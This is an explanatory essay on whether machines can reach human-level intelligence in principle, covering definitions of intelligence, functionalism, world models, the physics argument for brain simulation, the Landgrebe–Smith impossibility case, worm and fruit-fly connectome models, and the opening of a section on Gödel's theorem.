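# Can machines match human intelligence in principle, and how far could they go beyond present systems?

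## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science and engineering that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or finding the way through an unfamiliar building. Since the first electronic computers, people have argued over two questions about how far such machines can go. The first is whether anything in logic, physics or learning theory prevents a machine from modelling the world and reaching human intelligence. The second is how far present systems fall short of what machines could achieve, and what unit could be used to measure that gap.

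The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the first question its modern form in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes him as replacing "Can machines think?" with the question of whether it is theoretically possible for a digital computer with a finite program to answer an interrogator so well that the interrogator takes it for a human being. Something is possible in principle if no law of logic or nature rules it out, regardless of its cost, when it might arrive or whether engineers can build it today. A crewed flight to another star is possible in this sense, but a motor that does work forever without a source of energy is not. Possibility in practice also depends on money, chips, data and time.

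### Three claims about human-level machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though authors set the threshold differently. People often confuse three claims about AGI: that it is possible in principle, that present methods will produce it, and that it already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are AGI. Language models are neural networks that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and take actions. If Chen, Belkin and colleagues are right, the other two claims follow, because present methods have already produced AGI. But the first claim doesn't imply the second, and neither implies the third. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language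 models lead to human-level intelligence and is pursuing it with a different design.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) splits the claim about present methods into two questions: whether capabilities will keep growing as developers add computing power and data, and whether capabilities of that kind will ever amount to general intelligence. AAAI (2025), a panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, came with a survey of 475 researchers. According to TechSpot, 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that more computing power and data for current models would lead to AGI. Respondents who answered "very unlikely" could still be sure that some other kind of machine would reach AGI. The answers also predate all language models released since the spring of 2025.

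### Intelligence as performance

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, found recurring elements in many of their definitions: an individual deals with its surroundings, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to learn because it does not know those surroundings in advance. They summarized these elements as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives signals and acts on them, including a dog, a person or a program. The definition lists no particular capacities, so memory, planning and abstract thought count only through their effect on performance. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence this way because some intelligence tests include feats of memory and arithmetic that people once regarded as hallmarks of intelligence but that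 are trivial for a machine.

They also gave the idea a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent π can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments therefore count more. A ten-bit program gives a weight of about a thousandth, and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter described earlier, gets the highest score, but no real computer can run it. Nobody can calculate an actual system's score either, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) names this as the main drawback, since the formula is a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real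 agents directly. Practical tests have to use a sample of tasks, and the result depends on which tasks are chosen.

The informal version leaves unclear whether an adult is more intelligent than a young child, who fails at much that the adult finds easy but picks up new skills quickly. Legg and Hutter trace this ambiguity to how much time is allowed. Success at the first attempt may reflect experience, and success after unlimited time may reflect only trying every possible answer, so they settle on learning as fast as the problem permits. A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill.

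A chess program that beats every human is not generally intelligent, because it excels at only one task. Its skill also does not, by definition, mean that it understands chess. Understanding, in the sense that philosophers dispute, means grasping what words or symbols are about. Consciousness means having experiences. A proof that machines cannot be conscious would not in itself limit what they can do, and a machine's ability to do all human work would not prove that it felt anything.

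### Functionalism

Whether a machine could have a mind, and not only perform well, depends on what makes a state a mental state. Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, and on this view anything that stores information for later use is a memory (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The standard example is pain. A functionalist might describe it as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that produces the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity fills this role. If a silicon state filled it in an imaginary Martian, then on this view the Martian would be in pain too.

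The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view a computational form in the 1960s. He described a mind by a table of instructions such as "in state S, on input I, go into state S′ and produce output O", with probabilities where the outcome is uncertain. The table has to specify how internal states affect one another as well as the outward behaviour, because the belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if that person also wants to stay dry.

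The identity theory, functionalism's older rival, holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The usual objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that this seems to deny our beliefs and sensations to any creature with a different kind of brain, however similar its behaviour and organisation. Ned Block challenged functionalism in 1978 by imagining the population of China passing signals by telephone to imitate the neurons of one brain. He questioned whether this arrangement would have any experiences. If the callers reproduced every signal, however, they would also reproduce the brain's output, only much more slowly. Someone who rejects functionalism can therefore still accept that machines may match human performance.

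### Internal models, from a map to "what if"

An internal model, or world model, is information a system holds about how its surroundings are arranged and how they change, which it can use to make predictions. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things carry such models and use them to try out actions before taking them. The term is now applied to so many kinds of software that, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), there is no longer a consensus on what it means. Specifying how strong a model is meant clears up much of the confusion.

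For a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat, the weakest useful model is a map of where the walls and furniture stand, where the robot is, and whether the kitchen door is open. The map can omit the pattern on the wallpaper. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that, in general, a model captures the properties that matter for its purpose and leaves out the rest. But the map must hold more than the sensors currently register, since the robot cannot see the kitchen from the hall.

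A stronger model adds a rule for how actions change the state. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses the usual notation, p(s′ | s, a), for the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. By applying the rule repeatedly, the robot can work out a route to the kitchen before it moves. But errors accumulate. If each predicted step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of a hundred steps has only about a 37% chance of being right throughout.

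The strongest kind of model can answer "what if" questions about a past that did not happen. The rule for actions is enough to answer "What if I push the door?" but not "Would the door have opened this morning if I had pushed harder?" Suppose that a gentle push opens the door on half of all days, and so does a hard push. The door might jam on damp days and move freely on dry ones, whatever the force. Or it might need a hard push on damp days and a gentle one on dry days, when a hard push makes the latch catch. Both mechanisms give the same forecast of 50% for either action. Now suppose the robot pushed gently this morning and the door stayed shut. A hard push would also have failed under the first mechanism, but would certainly have worked under the second. To answer the question, the system must work out which hidden conditions held in that episode and then rerun it with one thing changed.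 The survey *World Models* (2026) sets out this requirement in general terms. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reproduces a well-known ladder by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which labels the same steps seeing, doing and imagining.

A model is different from a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A robot cleaner that turns left whenever it bumps into something has a policy but no map, and it may do well enough in a small flat. Scientists who study movement disagree about whether brains contain internal models. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* rejects the idea that the nervous system computes with them, so it would be premature to include them in the definition of intelligence.

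### How a neural network learns

Engineers can program a map into a robot by hand. Most current AI systems, however, are neural networks, which learn their content from data by a procedure that engineers specify. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Text or images enter as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the last layer produces an output. The weights are random at the start, so the first outputs are worthless. For each example in the training data, the computer calculates the output and expresses its difference from the right answer as a single number, the error. It then works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald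 Williams described this backward calculation, called backpropagation, in 1986, and it is still the standard method.

A network with one weight can illustrate the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by the weight, and the right answer is always three times the input. With a weight of 1 and an input of 2, the output is 2 when it should be 6. If the error is defined as half the square of the difference, it is 8, and its slope with respect to the weight is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the output rises to 3.6. The next step brings the weight to 2.28. After twenty steps, the weight has reached 3 to three decimal places without anyone entering that value.

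For a language model, the right answer is the next token in a text that somebody wrote. A token is the unit of text that the model processes, on average a little shorter than an English word. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the error is large when the token that follows had a low probability. Developers repeat the step over trillions of tokens, adjusting billions of weights, and then train the network further on good answers and with rewards for completed tasks. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

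This procedure neither requires nor excludes an internal model. Texts describe events, actions and their consequences, so, as Zhu observes, practice at predicting text is partly practice at predicting what actions lead to. Oh distinguishes explicit world models, where engineers can point to a separate component that computes the next state, from implicit ones, where the predictive structure is spread through the network. Researchers have to look for an implicit model by experiment.

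### The problem of units

People often ask whether machines could become ten times, or a million times, more intelligent than humans. Such comparisons require a scale with a true zero. *Absolutely Zero Evidence (2018)* illustrates this with temperature: 20 kelvin is twice as hot as 10 kelvin, but 20 degrees Fahrenheit is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary.

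IQ has no true zero either. It began as mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists later dropped mental age, and a modern score only shows where a person stands in a population whose average they set at 100. Legg and Hutter point out that this would work badly for machines, because their abilities may differ by many factors of ten and their population changes with every new product.

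Several related quantities do have units.

| Quantity | Unit | What "ten times" means |
|---|---|---|
| Data that a learner needs for a given skill | Tokens, words or examples | Ten times as much material |
| Computation | FLOP, one arithmetic operation; FLOP per second for speed | Ten times as many operations, or ten times the speed |
| Energy | Joules or kilowatt-hours | Ten times the consumption |
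| Test score | Share of tasks solved | Ten times as many tasks solved on that test, which says little about ability |
| Rating against opponents | Elo points | Nothing; only differences between ratings count |

Data, computation and energy are resources, and comparing how much of them systems use makes sense only at equal performance. More computation does not automatically mean more intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the example of running extra copies of a system, which makes no single copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might achieve more together. Equal gains in test scores need not represent equal gains in ability, since the last ten percentage points may contain all the hard problems. In the Elo system, used to rate chess players, a 400-point rating lead predicts that the stronger player will score about ten game points for every one the opponent scores.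 Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any predictions, so the ratio of two ratings has no meaning.

Some researchers have tried to build a scale of ability that does start from zero. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by how much they demand, with zero meaning no demand. But the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the paper relies partly on convention to treat this ordering as a scale with meaningful ratios. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, goes further and measures difficulty in bits. In his test, a system is given the start of a sequence, such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, and has to continue it (the pattern here is Mediterranean countries, clockwise). An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to state the pattern to a reference language model, plus the logarithm of the number of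 tokens that model then processes. Among twelve language models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

This is a real unit, but so far it applies to only one family of puzzles, and the number of bits depends on which language model serves as the reference. It also leaves open what "twice the ability" means. Each extra bit doubles the search a problem requires, so a system that can handle 200 bits would have twice the ability of one that can handle 100 if we count bits, and 2^100 times the ability if we count search steps. Until a convention settles this, any measure of present systems' room for improvement, meaning the distance between them and the best achievable systems, needs a stated unit.

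### Why one answer does not settle the other

Machines might be able to reach human-level intelligence but have little room to improve beyond it. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no intelligence can predict a fair coin better than half the time. If most valuable tasks were like these, AGI, once built, would stay roughly level with good human experts. It could go much further if most tasks allow performance far above that of the best humans. Machines might also never match humans across the board yet still outperform them by enormous factors at particular jobs, as pocket calculators have long done.

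Eddy Keming Chen, lead author of the essay that declares AGI already here, told Johnson of the University of California San Diego that public debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence", the level beyond any human. The answer to the second question can also depend on the unit of measurement. Two machines with perfect scores on the same exam cannot improve their scores, but one may still need a thousand times as much electricity as the other.

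## Simulating a brain: the argument from physics and the fruit fly

The most direct argument that machines can match human intelligence is that a computer could simulate a human brain. A brain is a physical object of limited size, and a suitable computer can simulate any such object. It could therefore do whatever a brain does, including reason, plan and hold a conversation. Critics dispute what a computer can simulate and what anyone would have to know about a brain before simulating it, though few deny that brains are physical.

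### Universal computers

A mechanical adding machine can only add. In 1936 Turing described a machine that can do the work of any other computing machine if it is given a description of that machine along with the data. The description is a list of instructions such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go into state 5". The universal machine looks up the instruction that applies, carries it out and looks up the next. It can add or play chess, depending on which machine's list it is given. People now call such a list a program, and every phone and laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory.

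The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, points out that logic alone does not explain why computer designers soon reach a point where extra hardware adds speed or memory but no new functions. Any two machines can be joined into a composite that computes everything either of them could, so one might expect ever more powerful machines without end. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church conjectured that the limit is universal, so that Turing's machine can compute whatever people would naturally regard as computable. Most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers have no program, because programs are finite strings of symbols and can all be put in one numbered list, but no such list can hold all of these functions.

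Church and Turing were thinking of procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. Deutsch extended their conjecture to nature, claiming that a universal computer that works by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that can exist. This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. "Perfectly" means that, with the right program, the computer would give the same outputs as the system for the same inputs, with the same probabilities where outcomes are random. "Finite means" excludes a machine that does infinitely many things in one step.

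Turing's machine fails this strict test in classical physics, where a particle's position can take a continuum of values. The machine accepts only finite strings, so it can only approximate the position in finer and finer steps. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, meaning one with a finite number of fully distinguishable states. The physics of black holes suggests that every bounded object has such a state space, and that a surface of area A can enclose at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. A sphere just large enough to hold a human brain has a surface of about a tenth of a square metre, for which the formula allows as many states as 10^68 bits can label, a finite number but one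 far too large for engineers to use.

A quantum computer solves some problems faster than an ordinary computer, but it can't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. So if the principle holds, an ordinary computer could in theory simulate a brain to any desired accuracy.

Deutsch leaves open whether nature obeys the principle and gives it the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because an untried program might still succeed, but it would have to be rejected if a well-tested theory contradicted it. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that brains use a process no algorithm can reproduce, and he bases this on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. The postulates of quantum theory alone would permit uncomputable processes, but nobody has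 found one in nature.

### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, built a forecast on this foundation. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

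He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless something stops people from using this capacity, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that follow laws, such as a heart or a kidney. He expects people to gain the capacity because computers can simulate microscopic processes as closely as desired, and because biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating organs. Emulating a brain would produce AI almost by definition, because it means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

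A simulated brain could produce real behaviour, whereas a simulated storm makes nobody wet. The brain contributes to behaviour by sending signals to muscles, and a computer wired to a loudspeaker or a robot can send real signals too. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument does not depend on whether such a machine would understand anything. He replies to Penrose that if brains do rely on some uncomputable quantum process, engineers could build devices that use the same process, and these would still be machines, though not computers in the usual sense. The objection he thinks most important is that something nonphysical helps to move the matter in the brain, and that engineers can neither copy nor create it. He sees little evidence for this, but does not regard the question as settled.

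Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He mentions luck as one way to resist this argument, and it is a serious objection. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, its inhabitants would look back on a history in which evolution had succeeded. Human existence proves that matter can be arranged so that it thinks, and that an unplanned process can arrive at the arrangement. That is enough to establish possibility in principle, but it does not show that anyone could repeat the feat within centuries.

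Copying is also limited, because a faithful copy of a person is about as clever as that person. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not make them more intelligent. Engineers could still run the copies on faster hardware, put them to work in large groups or modify them.

### The case for impossibility

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (October 2026) accept that the mind is physical but conclude that AGI is impossible. They have defended this view since their 2022 book, and the new paper replies directly to the argument from physics. They argue that computers execute algorithms and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what it does. They believe human intelligence comes from such a system.

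Landgrebe and Smith call such systems complex, in a technical sense. A complex system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts alter one another, its behaviour depends on context, and the range of states it can enter changes as it evolves. A mechanical clock may have hundreds of parts, but it is not complex in this sense because explicit equations describe what it does. Landgrebe and Smith count every organism as complex, and inanimate nature too.

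The central formal concept in their case is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Throwing a die is ergodic because one person who throws it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who throw it once each will both get an average close to 3.5. As an example of a non-ergodic process, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. Each round multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round, a gain of 5%. But one player who keeps going gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the typical player has about 50 cents,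 while a few huge fortunes raise the average to about $13,000.

The mathematical guarantee that a neural network trained on past examples will also do well on new ones depends on the new ones coming from the same source, with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so that the future always differs from any sample of the past. If so, a network can do very well in training and testing with no assurance of how it will behave afterwards. They make a similar argument about the universal approximation theorems, which prove that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The theorems do not show that training will find the right weights, and they apply only if there is a fixed function to approximate, which Landgrebe and Smith think a conversation does not have.

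They raise three objections to the argument from physics. First, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and physics has only incomplete models outside idealised settings. Second, even if the principle is true, simulating a system requires its equations and starting state. For a brain, these would have to cover some 10^26 interacting particles and an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them, and nobody can obtain those equations or measure that state. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single history and would not predict an open world.

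### How well the case holds up

The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program of a few lines captures it completely, including the ruin of the typical player, because the coin never changes. Anyone who has learned the two multipliers from past rounds knows all there is to know about future ones. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not put a process beyond modelling. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but their argument then depends on the further claim that human behaviour lacks the recurring patterns a model would need, which the paper does not prove. Even if modelling has no guarantee of success, that does not mean it is sure to fail.

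The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) responded to the book, not the later paper, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, but most of his points apply to both. He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot", one of which is logical impossibility. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for complex systems. They argue that known methods fail, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the hope that a mathematical revolution would supply better ones. Rapaport also notes that a complex systems textbook they cite describes those systems as algorithmic.

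In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This comes close to granting that AGI is possible in principle, though they insist that nobody will ever obtain the models.

Rapaport also denies that engineers must copy a brain. AI researchers want a machine with abilities within the human range, and the brains of people in that range differ in many details. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

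A machine also does not have to predict any particular brain to match human intelligence. The book warns that approximate models of complex systems drift away from reality exponentially fast. This drift makes weather forecasts useless after a few weeks, but a weather model that runs for a simulated year still produces plausible storms and seasons. Similarly, a simulated brain might think different thoughts from the original within seconds and still be just as competent.

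Evolution produced brains by variation and selection, and children's brains grow and learn, without anyone writing equations for them. Rapaport recalls Turing's suggestion that people might raise a machine from childhood in human society. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that optimisation, the mathematics behind machine learning, will ever yield an adequate model, even an implicit one that nobody writes down. They may be right about current methods, but children show that at least one physical learning process can produce human intelligence.

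Humans also have to cope with a non-ergodic world, which undermines the case for impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such a world without preparation, and they say that human brains have it. A finite physical system can therefore cope with an open world without a complete mathematical model of it, so the lack of such a model cannot be what stops a machine. An exact simulation of a person would have as much difficulty forecasting the future as the person does, but no more, and it would already have human-level intelligence. Rapaport adds that partial models may even be necessary, since a creature that took account of everything could never act.

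The remaining difficulty is practical, because nobody can measure 10^26 particles or write down their equations. This matters only if thinking depends on that much detail. Biologists can test whether it does by simulating small nervous systems in less detail and checking what the simulations get wrong.

### The worm

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation more sharply than Chalmers does. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary would be a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. To build an emulation, researchers need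 a map of the nervous system's wiring, recordings of its activity and a running model, preferably inside a simulated body.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, biologists published its connectome, or wiring diagram, which they pieced together from electron microscope images of several animals. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

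OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. The project still aims to make the worm follow chemical or temperature gradients and learn from experience, as real worms do. Signals in the simulation run from the neurons to the body but not back. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic sensory integration and realistic zigzag movement. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one integrative worm model as a model of a specific kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

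The worm's few neurons are hard to simulate partly because the wiring doesn't fully show how signals flow. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often flowed differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also release substances that act outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of these substances, and the wiring diagram shows none of them. Modellers also have electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that govern a cell's voltage, and have to take the remaining values from other species.

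Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring diagram. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but the work did not include senses or behaviour. Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm yet, forty years after the first wiring diagram.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, but biologists know what many of its individual cell types do, so they can check a model cell by cell. The FlyWire project mapped the brain of an adult fly with electron microscopes, AI software that traced the neurons, and a large community of people who corrected the tracing. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Each neuron follows the same rule, which *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster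 Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) writes as

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g)/τₘ and dg/dt = −g/τ_g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ its resting value and g the input from other neurons. Input pushes the voltage up or down and then fades over a time τ_g. The voltage leaks back towards rest over a time τₘ. When v crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, the voltage resets, and the neuron stays silent for a moment. Each firing changes the input to downstream neurons, more strongly where there are more synapses. The chemical the neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits them, and software predicts that chemical from the microscope images.

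The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions and the substances that adjust whole circuits at once. It still predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on flies confirmed most of these predictions, according to Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Such tests exercise only a small part of the brain. The Loihi 2 paper reran the model on brain-inspired chips and stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and the activity stayed largely within a few hundred of some 140,000 neurons. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) extends the approach to vision by sending signals into the right eye of a 138,639-neuron model and measuring which angles the neurons further along respond to.

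Minnick and colleagues put the same equations to a harder test. They used a female fly's connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so signals could run from the senses to the legs. Their model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept all the published parameters and did not train the network.

They first tested the simulated brain without a body. They set a pass mark for each of 15 pathways whose function was already known, then stimulated the pathways. As a control, they repeated the tests on a rewired network in which every neuron kept the number and sign of its connections but had different partners. Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and bitter tastes suppressed that response. Neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, the cell that triggers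 an escape jump. Four more pathways worked only in part or under altered conditions, and four failed.

Several of the shortfalls have identifiable causes. In a real fly, the giant fibre reaches the motor neuron for jumping partly through gap junctions. The model has no gap junctions, so the signal did not reach the motor neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. Some other neurons had an effect only when the researchers supplied background activity, because the model has no activity without input.

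They then put the network into a simulated body and let 20 simulated flies search nine arenas, where walls hid 32 odour sources in total.

| Version of the fly | Sources reached, average out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired, with the same number and sign of connections | 5.80 |
| Without a working mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

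The comparison with the rewired network is the most informative, because the two networks differ only in which neuron connects to which. The simulated fly also needed feedback from its senses. It reached 2% of the sources when the researchers replayed its leg commands with its senses switched off. When they weakened the synapses through which real flies learn to avoid a smell, the simulated fly began to turn away from an odour it had approached before.

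Part of this success comes from two fixed rules that the researchers designed. One turns odours into firing in sensory neurons, and the other turns firing in leg motor neurons into forward steps, so the network did not have to coordinate the joints of six legs. The model also gets some details wrong. A stronger signal to the legs on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. An odour activates 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To lower that figure, the researchers had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of their original strength. The software also misidentified the chemical released by a large neuron that should inhibit the mushroom body's main cells, so in the model the neuron excites them.

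Training would have hidden many of these errors. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome as the network controlling a walking body. But if researchers train such a network for its task, its success no longer shows how much the wiring contributes.

The untrained fly model bears on the objection about 10^26 particles because it contains no particle positions. Two short equations per neuron and a count of synapses were enough for the simulated fly to find its way around obstacles to a smell. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that they have always accepted partial models, and that finding a smell is much simpler than open-ended conversation. But researchers can now measure how much detail a behaviour needs by adding or removing one component of the model at a time.

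### From the fly to the mouse and the human

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain the size of a fly's. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip. A mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is harder to simulate because nobody has mapped all of its connections. The largest piece mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain's volume, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

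Modellers who want a larger piece therefore have to infer most of the connections from statistical rules. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the mouse and human simulations as proofs of concept. The largest show that a computer can run a model of that size, but give little evidence about whether the model resembles any real brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* likewise accepts that computers can model every firing neuron in a whole hemisphere, but warns that these models require so many assumptions and so much computation that they are hard to fit to an individual or to interpret. For a whole mouse brain built from simple neurons, the obstacle is memory rather than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simulation needs about 10^14 FLOP per second, which one advanced chip can deliver, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such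 a chip holds.

Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Software is now reducing the amount of human proofreading needed. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. In the best human sample so far, a cubic millimetre of cortex, researchers have identified about 16,000 cells and fully checked 104 neurons.

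Recording a brain's activity is even harder than mapping its wiring, because dead tissue can be imaged over years but activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future. Their minimum standard for emulation includes verified wiring, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical modulators. The untrained fly simulation falls short of this standard because it has point-like neurons and largely fixed connections.

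The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now see human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades away. The field is small and stands to gain from optimism. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and they hope their report will attract more. The falling cost of mapping brains supports the forecast, but researchers would also have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, even in a worm.

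## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians are not machines

A computer could not simulate a mathematician, even from a perfect map of their neurons, if the brain does something no algorithm can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that it does, and both start from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

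### A true sentence without a proof

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it without understanding its subject. A system proves a statement if some proof ends with that statement, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

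Gödel gave every statement and proof a code number, so "Proof y ends with statement x" becomes a relation between two whole numbers that anyone can check by calculation. For any system F that contains basic arithmetic and whose rules a computer can apply, he showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in F." This statement is now called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F).

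If F proved G(F), that proof would have a code number, and a calculation in F could confirm that the number belongs to a proof of G(F). F would then prove that G(F) has a proof in F. But G(F) means that it has no such proof, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is the general result that every consistent system of this kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. His second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

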